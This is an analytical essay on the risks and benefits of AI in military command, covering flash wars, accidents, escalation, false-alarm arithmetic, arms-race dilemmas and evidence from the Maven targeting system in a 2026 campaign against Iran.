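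His best reply to this fear is that leaders dislike losing control and generally avoid commitments that would take decisions about escalation out of their hands. Armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons, and they want systems that work, so they have strong reasons to test software and to train operators to question it. Nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, so faster conventional war adds less new pressure than it first seems to. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly supported AI elsewhere in the armed forces. But after reading Lowther and McGiffin's claim that America needs an automated nuclear response, he answered "No. We do not," according to Klare.

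This argument is strong for states that are confident their weapons would survive a first strike. It is weaker for leaders who expect to die in one, because they would lose more control by dying than by delegating. American presidents also disliked losing control, yet some American commanders held pre-delegated nuclear authority for decades. The argument may also apply differently to autocracies. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their soldiers and may want automated systems that a few loyalists can run from a central post. A ruler who fears a coup could feel that giving authority to a machine increases his control. Horowitz also treats Russia as a large exception to his claim that states will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead, though outsiders dispute how far the project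 has progressed.

### Flash wars and flash crashes

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk on autonomous weapons and deterrence, also the subject of Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. He focuses on two features of such weapons: they may act faster, and people may have less control over them. A weapon can have just one of these features. A missile that an officer approves within seconds is fast but under human control, while a sea mine is slow and nobody controls it once it is laid. A "flash war", in which two automated forces escalate against each other before people can intervene, requires both. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, compared this danger with stock-market flash crashes and called a flash war "downright disastrous".

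Altmann and Sauer describe how a war might begin between two states that have deployed swarms close to each other in a severe crisis. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One side's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and its swarm fires. The other side's software correctly detects an attack and fires back. Neither side could have tested this encounter in advance, because neither had access to the other's software.

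Commercial algorithms have already interacted in this way. In April 2011, according to Altmann and Sauer, two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. This can happen if one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's and the other always sets its price 30 per cent above. Each round then raises the price by about 29 per cent, and a $30 book passes $20 million after 54 rounds. Each program follows a sensible rule, and neither has malfunctioned. Nobody bought the book, and one seller eventually intervened.

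The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did more damage. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, played an essential part in the collapse of share prices on the New York Stock Exchange. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far, stopped the fall. Regulators have since improved these rules, but Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that small crashes and interventions still occurred daily.

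Trading halts work because one authority can impose them on everyone in the market at once, but states at war have no such authority above them. A state could build a halt into its own forces, such as allowing a swarm ten shots before an officer must approve more. But if the other side has no similar limit, the swarm that stops may be destroyed while it waits. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the pause, even though it would protect both. Deaths also can't be reversed the way exchanges can cancel trades after a crash.

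But military forces also face delays that traders do not. A missile still takes time to cross an ocean, however quickly a computer orders its launch, so leaders have some time between one exchange and the next. They have almost none when swarms fight a kilometre apart or programs attack each other's computer networks. If each side replies to an attack with a fifth more force than it received, the twentieth reply is 38 times as heavy as the first shot. At one reply a day, two headquarters would take almost three weeks to reach that point, which gives their governments time to stop, but machines replying once a second would reach it in 20 seconds.

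A flash skirmish therefore seems more likely than a flash war. The two swarms might destroy each other within a minute, but people would then have to decide whether to continue. The two sides would not agree on who fired first, so the skirmish could still lead to a war, but not as fast as a market crash. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism does not apply when only one side has such weapons.

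Klare describes a nuclear version in which each country's software classifies the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. Each side's computers order preparatory moves in response to the other's until missiles are launched. He thinks software would have trouble distinguishing a routine troop rotation from the start of an offensive, since the difference often lies in the political situation rather than the movement itself. His scenario requires governments to let computers change the alert level of nuclear forces, or officers to accept every change the computers recommend. The objection that leaders dislike losing control applies strongly to the first case but less to the second, where officers approve each small step because it seems prudent.

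### Accidents in complex systems

An automated command network can also fail without enemy interference. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and each step follows so closely on the last that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

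Automated command tends to connect more components, which increases the number of ways they can affect each other. Ten connected components have 45 possible pairs, and 100 have 4,950. Faster processing also removes the gaps between steps, when people could catch mistakes. If a staff takes a day to confirm that a shape under the trees is a missile launcher, somebody may drive past in that time and see that it is a logging lorry, but a ten-minute targeting cycle leaves no time for this. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, published by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, discusses Svod, a Russian system that combines data from drones, sensors and battlefield reports for commanders and forward units, and warns that highly networked systems of this kind create new openings for hackers and false data.

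Adding safeguards does not always help, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest. Horowitz accepts that the elaborate procedures around nuclear weapons may not reduce the chance of an accident and may even increase it. But he does not think inattention is the reason when they fail.

A bigger problem with Perrow's theory is that it implies an accident will happen eventually but gives no rate. A defence ministry needs to know whether to expect one in ten years or in ten thousand before it can weigh the risk against a measurable gain. Most accidents also do not start wars. American Patriot missiles killed members of friendly forces in 2003 without widening the conflict. An accident starts a war only if it harms a rival that believes it was deliberate and retaliates before an explanation arrives. Perrow's theory also implies that loosening the coupling would reduce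 the risk. If a headquarters uses the time that software saves to check the target again, the whole system may be safer than before.

### Lost time for signals and diplomacy

The faster events move, the more likely an explanation is to arrive too late. Boyd's followers want the enemy's orders to arrive too late to fit the situation, and the same delay affects diplomatic messages. Suppose a government halts its tanks to signal that it wants to negotiate, and the other side needs three hours to notice the halt, discuss it and change its orders. If each army acts every six hours, the other side can respond before the next move. If each acts every 30 minutes, six more moves take place first, and any one of them may convince the first government that its offer has failed.

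Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of war between great powers during the Cold War partly to this kind of slack. They argue that many proxy wars carried a continuous risk of escalation, but the great powers communicated with each other, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear limits. They also had some distance from the local forces they supported, so neither side had to treat every act by the other's ally as the other's own. Altmann and Sauer make a similar point about false nuclear alarms, which officials had some chance to check because bombers took hours to arrive and, after the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow and Washington had a hotline.

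Less time also makes threats harder to control. Schelling described brinkmanship as a contest in which each side deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither wants, hoping that the other will back down first. The contest can end peacefully only if one side has time to back down. War on the Rocks applied his theory to AI and argued that greater speed, shorter deliberation and false information make the result more random.

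Faster command can make war more likely even if no machine makes an error. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes warning of a military move from understanding its purpose. In May 2024, China held military exercises around Taiwan shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Sensors could show where the ships were, but not whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing to fight. Governments need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an opponent intends, so faster warning can lead them to act before they understand. The opponent may then see extra surveillance as a search for targets, and consultations with allies as an attempt to form a hostile coalition. Each side ends up responding partly to reactions that its own precautions caused.

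But a government that gets an earlier warning does not have to act earlier, and the same software could help it notice that the other side's tanks have stopped. RSIS itself says that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes dangerous. It proposes that before responding to a warning, leaders ask whether the response would be visible, whether they could reverse it, and whether it would commit them to anything or limit their later choices. Putting a staff on alert inside its own building passes all four tests, while sending missile launchers out of barracks fails at least the first because the other side could see it. This advice is sensible and would keep much of the benefit of early warning. However, the commentary's case against faster warning rests on reasoning, since none of its examples is a crisis that AI shortened.

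### Racing to field unready systems

States could avoid many of these dangers by testing their systems longer or by keeping people in control, but each may expect its rivals to do neither. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, who said in 2016, while in office, that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for tasks that happen faster than people can react, such as electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. The American promise of restraint therefore depended partly on a guess about what others would do.

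Such guesses are hard to check. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and Altmann and Sauer note that the difference could be a single checkbox in the software. The owner could change that setting within hours of an inspection. The software is also easy to copy or steal, so a country that leads in autonomous weapons is unlikely to keep its lead for long. To make restraint verifiable, Altmann and Sauer suggest that weapons keep secure records of the commands they receive, which an international body could examine after a suspected violation. These records would help establish what happened in an attack, but they would not reassure a government that fears another.

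Kempkey and colleagues think war adds to the pressure to use a system before it is reliable, because armies can be short of people and time. Sales claims and rumours can have a similar effect in peacetime. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes hype as one reason states test and field new weapons, and Project Ploughshares quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind".

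The evidence that armed forces rush to adopt new technology is mixed. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Armies have also adopted better weapons too slowly. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, which probably harmed their army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. In nuclear warning, officers with too little trust in a program might ignore it when it would have exposed a false alarm.

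Horowitz expects the greatest danger when enthusiasm is high enough for armies to deploy a system that still has serious faults. Armies will not want the technology if it improves slowly, and if it improves quickly, the faults may disappear before they matter. Horowitz does not claim that competition always leads to recklessness. He also expects that governments may be divided, with political leaders who fear a fast war pushing for adoption while officers hold back.

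A race to improve command software can also start a race to build missiles. Suppose a government wants 20 missiles to survive a first strike. If an attack would destroy 80 per cent of its force, it needs 100 missiles. If better targeting raises the figure to 95 per cent, it needs 400. Schelling saw that concern about surprise attack could reverse the usual case for disarmament, since a low limit on missile numbers might leave too few after an attack to deter anyone. Faster targeting may therefore force governments to choose between building more weapons and accepting a greater temptation to strike first.

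A temporary lead also tempts leaders to attack before they lose it. Tierney (2024) argues that leaders who think war is inevitable, and that they would do better now than later, can bring about the war they expect. In the game, such a leader estimates *p* at close to 100 per cent, and no realistic improvement in defence would persuade her to wait.

An unready system may also be dangerous before anyone uses it. A rival decides whether to strike based on the losses it expects, and it rarely sees another country's test results. Suppose a ministry announces that its software can find mobile missile launchers within minutes, when in fact the software barely works. The ministry's army gains almost nothing, but a rival that believes the announcement will expect to lose more by waiting, so it will become more willing to strike first, just as it would if the software worked.

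## Calculating whether the gains exceed the risk

Many judgements about military AI compare a gain with a risk without giving figures for either. For example, Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, expects the dangers of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits. Checking such a claim requires a common unit. Lives are the obvious choice, since supporters say automated command saves lives and critics fear it could lead to a war that would take them.

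Let *G* be the number of lives that automated command saves in an average year, *L* the number that a catastrophic war would cost, and Δ*p* the amount by which automated command raises the yearly probability of that war. Adopting it is then worthwhile if

*G* > Δ*p* × *L*.

Suppose the software saves 1,000 lives a year and the war would kill 10 million people. The two sides are equal when Δ*p* is 1 in 10,000. If the software adds more risk than that, it causes more deaths on average than it prevents. These figures are invented, and the break-even risk depends on them. If the war would kill 100 million people, the break-even risk would fall to 1 in 100,000.

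The result also depends on whose deaths a government counts. If it counts only its own citizens, who would be 2 million of the 10 million dead, it will accept an added risk of 1 in 2,000, five times what it would accept if it counted everyone.

Some people would refuse to average. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a history of the Cuban missile crisis in which the "hawks" wanted whatever was most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the "doves" wanted whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war, even if it worked less well. The break-even rule lies between the two positions. A dove can fairly object that 10 million deaths in one war are worse than the same number spread over 10,000 years, because a society may not recover from the war.

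### Measuring a risk of 1 in 10,000

Experience can't show whether an added risk is below the break-even figure. It would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophic war to establish, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the yearly risk was under 1 in 10,000. Even that would only put a limit on the total risk. Measuring how much of it the software adds would require a second, similar world without the software.

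Expert judgement is the usual substitute. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread over twenty years, these are yearly risks of about 26 and 5 in 10,000. The difference between the two yearly risks is about twenty times the break-even figure.

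Their answers still help estimate how small an increase in risk would cancel the gain. If the experts are right, software that raised the existing risk by a twenty-fifth would cause as many deaths as it prevented. If the superforecasters are right, it would have to raise the risk by a fifth. The median expert also thought that a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter. If that is right, a change in how leaders receive warnings could plausibly shift the risk by a twenty-fifth, in either direction.

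Individual forecasters disagree far more than these medians suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment, in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000. Carnegie then held three workshops of its own with 36 experts and again found enormous disagreement. Its researchers attributed this mainly to different beliefs about how wars escalate, and less to faults in forecasting as a method.

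An engineer might avoid forecasting wars and estimate the reliability of the machinery instead. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, as American regulators have done for large releases of radioactive material from reactors. They suggest 1 in 10 million a year. To check a system against that ceiling, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails. With invented figures:

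- the software produces false threat data once in ten years;
- a backup system misses the error one time in 1,000;
- the operators miss it one time in 100;
- the leader orders a launch one time in ten.

The product is exactly 1 in 10 million a year. But if the operators see only what the backup system shows them, they might miss half of the errors that the backup misses. The risk would then rise to 1 in 200,000 a year, fifty times the ceiling. National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that analysts must count such dependencies and will underestimate the risk if they omit whole classes of scenario.

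If an accidental launch killed 10 million people, a system that met this ceiling would cause one death a year on average, so almost any real gain would justify the risk. But it is hard to show that a system meets the ceiling, and Saltini and Pan accept that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky, rather than estimating a probability: mistakes matter little, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against the facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and a separate safeguard limits the damage if the AI fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while software that recommends a course of action during a war meets few. Lin calls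 the conditions incommensurate, meaning that no single scale can combine them, and he would count how many a system satisfies. His list is a sensible way to rank uses by danger, but it can't settle whether a dangerous use with a very large benefit is worth having, which is the case that supporters and critics dispute.

### When the rival adopts too

The gain of 1,000 lives saved in the example may also disappear. If an army saves lives because it acts faster than its enemy, it loses that gain once the enemy is equally fast. The added risk of war remains, and it may grow because two automated forces can now misread each other.

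Suppose that a country saves 3,000 lives a year if it alone has automated command, and that its rival then loses 3,000 more. Suppose also that each country's adoption raises the risk of a catastrophic war enough that each loses an average of 1,000 more lives a year. The table shows the results in thousands of lives a year, with country A's result first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
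| **A adopts** | +2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by adopting whether B abstains (+2 against 0) or adopts (−2 against −4), and the same holds for B. Both therefore adopt, and each loses 2,000 more lives a year than if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to escape than the first-strike game because a government gains by adopting even if it is certain that its rival will not. In the first-strike game, two governments that trust each other can both wait.

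An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, but limits on software are as hard to verify in command systems as in drones. Lin thinks even on-site inspections would help little. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that British and American weather aircraft detected a secret Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and doubts that anything similar will reveal a rival's progress in AI.

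Some gains remain even when both sides automate command. Software that stops an army from bombing a wedding or its own troops saves lives even if the enemy has the same software. The same is true of catching exhausted staff's errors and improving maintenance. Software that recognises a false alarm also benefits the rival, which would otherwise have suffered the retaliation.

These lasting gains can end the dilemma if they are large enough. In the table, they would have to exceed 2,000 lives a year for each country, which is the number of expected deaths from the risk that the two adoptions add together. If the gains are 3,000, each country gains 1,000 overall when both adopt. If they are only 1,000, both still adopt and both still lose. So if automated command saves lives, it matters a great deal how. If 800 of the original 1,000 lives come from outpacing the enemy and 200 from fewer mistaken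 strikes, only the 200 remain once the enemy catches up, and the break-even risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Even the 200 depend on how the army uses its software. If it halves the share of strikes that are mistaken but carries out three times as many strikes, it makes 50% more mistakes.

The dilemma also disappears if the relative advantage is small. Suppose automatic nuclear launch would save its owner 1,000 lives a year but add a risk expected to take 2,000 a year. No government would want it, even if its rival had it. This may explain why the United States, Britain, France and China have been willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons without a way to check on each other. They have less reason to make such a promise about conventional command, where speed brings larger advantages.

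### How often an alarm is real

Whether software raises or lowers the risk of war depends partly on what people do with its warnings. Suppose a system checks for incoming missiles once an hour, and the chance of a real attack in any hour is 1 in a million. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 hour out of 100,000. These numbers are illustrative.

About 91 per cent of the system's alarms would be false, even though it would detect 99.9 per cent of attacks. Over ten billion hours there would be 10,000 attacks, and the system would detect 9,990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Because attacks are so rare, even a tiny error rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) applies the same logic, known as Bayesian reasoning, to false alarms and missed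 warnings.

Now suppose an officer reviews each alarm before it reaches the country's leader. She rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the real ones. If she comes to defer to the machine, she might reject only half of the false alarms.

| Case | Real alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 9,990 | 100,000 | 9% |
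| Careful officer | 9,490 | 10,000 | 49% |
| Deferential officer | 9,490 | 50,000 | 16% |
| Deferential officer, better software | 9,490 | 5,000 | 65% |

The system raises a false alarm about once in 11 years. With a careful officer, a false alarm reaches the leader once every 114 years, and with a deferential officer, once every 23. If leaders fired in response to one in 350 of the false alarms that reached them, the officer's deference alone would add a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the break-even figure at which the added risk cancels the 1,000 lives saved.

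The last row of the table supports the other side. In that row, the software raises only a tenth as many false alarms, and fewer reach the leader than with the careful officer and the old software. When officers defer to the software, five times as many false alarms get through, so the new software must raise less than a fifth as many for the arrangement to be safer. An armed force could test for this without estimating the probability of war, by measuring how often its software raises false alarms and how often its officers catch planted ones.

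The detection rate is harder to establish. In Breaking Defense (2025), Paul Scharre pointed out that self-driving cars still crash on highways, for which there is abundant training data, and asked what data exists for nuclear war. Horowitz replies to this kind of objection in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), an interview about his work in Texas National Security Review. He says the people who watch for missiles today have also learned from simulated attacks, so the machine should be compared with whoever did the job before. That is fair, but a person and a machine trained on the same simulations may share blind spots, which would make the person a poor check on the machine.

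An officer can reject 90 per cent of false alarms only if she has information that the machine lacks. Lin cites November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. A realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce, so he thinks an AI that combined all the sensor readings would almost certainly have reported an attack. Recognising the mistake took someone who could consider more than the sensor data. By the same reasoning, a leader who receives one confident recommendation from a fully automated chain is formally in the loop but has no other information to judge it by.

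The leader's beliefs matter at least as much as the officer's. If the chance of attack in a severe crisis rose to 1 in 10,000 an hour, 91 per cent of unchecked alarms would be real. A leader who wrongly believed it had risen that far would treat a warning as almost certainly real when the chance was only 9 per cent.

### Overconfidence, mistrust and calibration

Horowitz's March 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, offers a theory of when people defer too much. He argues that the dangers of a military technology depend less on how well it works than on the gap between its actual and perceived performance. That gap changes, so optimists and pessimists about AI could both be right at different times.

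At first, people tend to be overconfident in a new system, expecting it to solve everything and no longer looking for its mistakes. In the interview, Horowitz describes people who trust an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time as if it were right 95 per cent of the time. People are more tempted to overtrust a program that is right nine times in ten than one that is no better than a coin toss, so better software can make them less careful before it is reliable enough to justify their trust. Horowitz considers this period of overconfidence the most dangerous for strategic stability, and it corresponds to the deferential officer in the table.

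After failures and disappointments, people trust a technology less than they should even as it improves, as Union generals did with repeating rifles. A warning staff in this "trust gap" might refuse the better software in the last row of the table. With enough experience and training, people reach "calibration", where their trust matches the system's performance.

Horowitz borrows part of this pattern from the "hype cycle" that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe business technology. He admits that not every product follows it, and that DVD players, for example, improved and spread steadily. An early accident can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He thinks a little mistrust may be useful in missile warning, because officers who doubt a good system keep checking it.

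The last stage has a difficulty that the theory does not resolve. People learn how much to trust a system by seeing when it was right. Warning officers see many quiet days and an occasional false alarm, but never a real attack, so they can't learn from experience how well the system detects one. An armed force that replaces its software every year may also return to overconfidence each time. Horowitz relies on education, and on younger officers who grew up with algorithms and know how often those algorithms are wrong.

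### Which governments will take the risk

Horowitz also expects governments that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Suppose automation would halve the chance that an enemy's first strike prevents a country from retaliating. A country that puts that chance at 40 per cent would reduce it by 20 percentage points, while one that puts it at 1 per cent would reduce it by only half a point and accept the same danger of a mistaken launch. Horowitz therefore worries more about North Korea and perhaps Pakistan than about the United States, and he thinks Russia's sense of conventional inferiority may help to explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan make a similar prediction about states that see themselves at a strategic disadvantage.

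He adds regime type as a separate influence. Distrust makes automated forces attractive to autocrats, and it extends to officers who might refuse an order to launch. But autocrats may hesitate at first to give power to a machine. Beliefs about accidents matter too. People who think luck prevented nuclear war in the past should fear any added complexity, while those who credit planning and training can expect the same methods to work for AI.

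Horowitz admits that empirical evidence is lacking here too, and calls the link between second-strike confidence and automation a question for the years ahead.

Testing that link would require observing a government's confidence, which is very hard. A vulnerable state may claim that its forces are safe in order to deter an attack, and a secure one may claim to be vulnerable in order to justify buying more weapons. Outsiders can count submarines and mobile launchers, but the counts don't show what a state's leaders believe. China's nuclear build-up might reflect doubts that its forces would survive an American first strike, although Horowitz says that it has several motives. And if analysts infer a lack of confidence from a state's decision to automate, no evidence could disprove the theory. Horowitz also concedes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, so the outcome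 is hidden too. He told Texas National Security Review that he has no idea what North Korea actually thinks about AI and nuclear weapons.

The few cases that outsiders can see give the theory mixed support. Perimeter fits, because Soviet leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. America's decades of pre-delegated launch authority fit less well, since the United States had submarines that could survive an attack. The theory works better if confidence in a second strike includes expecting someone to be alive to order it, as well as expecting the missiles to survive. China is an autocracy with reasons to doubt its second strike, yet it has endorsed human control. This suggests either that the theory is too pessimistic or that China gives up little by making the promise. Experts also don't all share the theory's premise. The median respondent to Williams and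 colleagues did not raise the estimated risk of catastrophe when asked to suppose that missile submarines had become easier to detect.

In the interview, Horowitz himself raised a more worrying possibility, that only the United States may have a second strike its leaders can rely on. Russia and China have feared an American strike on their leadership for decades. If they feel as exposed as North Korea does, the reassuring half of his theory applies only to the United States and possibly Britain and France.

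The argument is much weaker outside the nuclear domain. A country with a secure second strike doesn't need speed because its retaliation can wait. An air force that loses its runways in the first hour has no comparable reserve, so it may want faster command however safe its country's submarines are. Horowitz himself thinks the Pentagon has been too slow to expand uses of AI that have proved effective. But fast conventional forces can push less secure nuclear states towards launch on warning, so a country confident in its second strike could keep AI out of its own nuclear command and still increase the risk that a rival will automate.

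Lin gives the example of an AI that attacks the satellites guiding an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the attack creates the same danger that Posen saw in attacks on Soviet radars, even though neither side has put AI into its nuclear command.

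## What recent wars show about the gains

The break-even calculation requires an estimate of how many lives automated command saves, but the evidence from recent wars measures other things, such as targets struck, hours saved and staff no longer needed. Most of this evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, and most of the figures come from the government that uses it.

### From data feeds to a strike order

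The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because its cameras recorded far more than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the example of Maxar, a commercial satellite company whose images from a single day would take one analyst 85 years to review.

The project's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, also wanted all the intelligence on one digital map, a kind of Google Earth for war. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on the project drew on a year of weekly conversations with Cukor. He had hoped Google would build the map, but its employees protested, the company did not renew its contract, and Palantir built it instead.

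CSIS describes how the system works, partly from the Pentagon's public demonstrations:

1. It collects data from many sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The version used by Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had 179 sources in 2024.
2. Vision models label possible targets, which appear on the screen in yellow boxes. People confirm or reject the labels.
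3. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike from the same screen.
5. Drones or satellites watch the result, and the user reviews it.

Much of the benefit may come from bringing data together in one place, which doesn't require AI. Staffs used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Cukor recalled that staffs spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

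Maven is a decision-support system because a commander still makes the final decision to strike, but it also does earlier work in the process that people used to do. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found six points in the decision cycle where a person had been involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor.

Palantir later added large language models, and from late 2024 it used Anthropic's Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and that after a strike it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude only as an add-on that helps the other programs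 work together and does not itself recommend targets. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because even a program that only sorts other programs' detections influences what an officer looks at first. A former technology chief of the project told Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of detections over time. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, and has recruited other suppliers.

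### The campaign against Iran in figures

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. These are the main public claims about its speed and scale.

| Claim | What it measures | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | US Central Command |
| About 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | White House and Pentagon |
| "Days into seconds" | Targeting time, with no steps specified | The Pentagon's AI chief |
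| Weeks to hours | Time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region | The Pentagon's AI chief |
| From 1,000 to 5,000 a day | Targets the system could process before and after it had language models | Katrina Manson |

The total of 13,000 averages about 340 targets a day, but the pace slowed. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalled that the count had reached about 6,000 within ten days. That leaves roughly 7,000 for the other 28 days, or about 250 a day, a quarter of the first day's rate.

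The first day's count also depended on work done before the war. According to Defense One, an intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, and other officers match the targets to weapons and turn the result into a war plan. The software's speed matters less for a bunker that has been in the database for years than for a missile launcher that moved an hour ago. Manson thinks many of the targets in Iran were like the launcher, but the published totals do not separate the two kinds.

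GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's figures for Maven's capacity. They probably come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who according to CSIS told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. A "processed" target may be one that an analyst looks at and rejects, so the number processed isn't directly comparable with the number of strikes. Still, if Maven could process 5,000 targets a day and American forces struck 340, processing probably didn't hold them back. They may have been short of aircraft, munitions or places worth hitting. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the war had exposed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions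 stock. An army short of missiles gains little speed from software that finds targets faster, though it could use the spare capacity to choose them more carefully.

Comparisons with earlier wars don't agree either. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100. Mosley (2026), in *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran*, calls the same figure nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" campaign against Iraq in 2003, which implies over 500. If American forces could strike 500 targets in a day in 2003, Maven cannot have increased their capacity tenfold. CSIS also attributes the 1,000 targets to the United States alone, while Mosley attributes them to the United States and Israel together.

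### Seconds, but for which step?

The boldest claim about time saved comes from Stanley (2026). In *Written Statement for the Record*, his May testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". Central Command made a narrower claim, that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days sometimes take seconds.

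Suppose analysing a target takes two days, and approving the strike, assigning an aircraft and flying there take six hours. If software cuts the analysis to 30 seconds, that step becomes 5,760 times faster, but the whole sequence becomes only nine times faster, falling from 54 hours to about six. That would still be a great advantage against a launcher that moves every night. Stanley's other claim, that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region now takes hours instead of weeks, is easier to believe because it concerns staff work alone. His remark in September that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked, is also easier to believe.

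Stanley also has an interest in the answer. His office took over Maven this spring, and the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its next budget. He told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether such warfare works but how to extend it to three million users. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of results from Iran and supplied usage figures instead. Classified use of Maven had risen by 89 per cent in a month, and daily use had peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. These figures show that staffs relied heavily on the system, but not whether they chose their targets well.

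### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence of saved labour predates the Iran war and comes from exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Units practise finding, choosing and striking targets, beginning with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the earlier cell as the most efficient in American military history.

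Even if the true saving were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it would be remarkable. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war twenty years apart, and satellites, communications and ordinary software also improved in that time. Probasco's team interviewed people in the unit, the Pentagon and the contractors, and watched one development exercise. She wanted to explain how the Army built the system, so she did not run a controlled test of how well it works.

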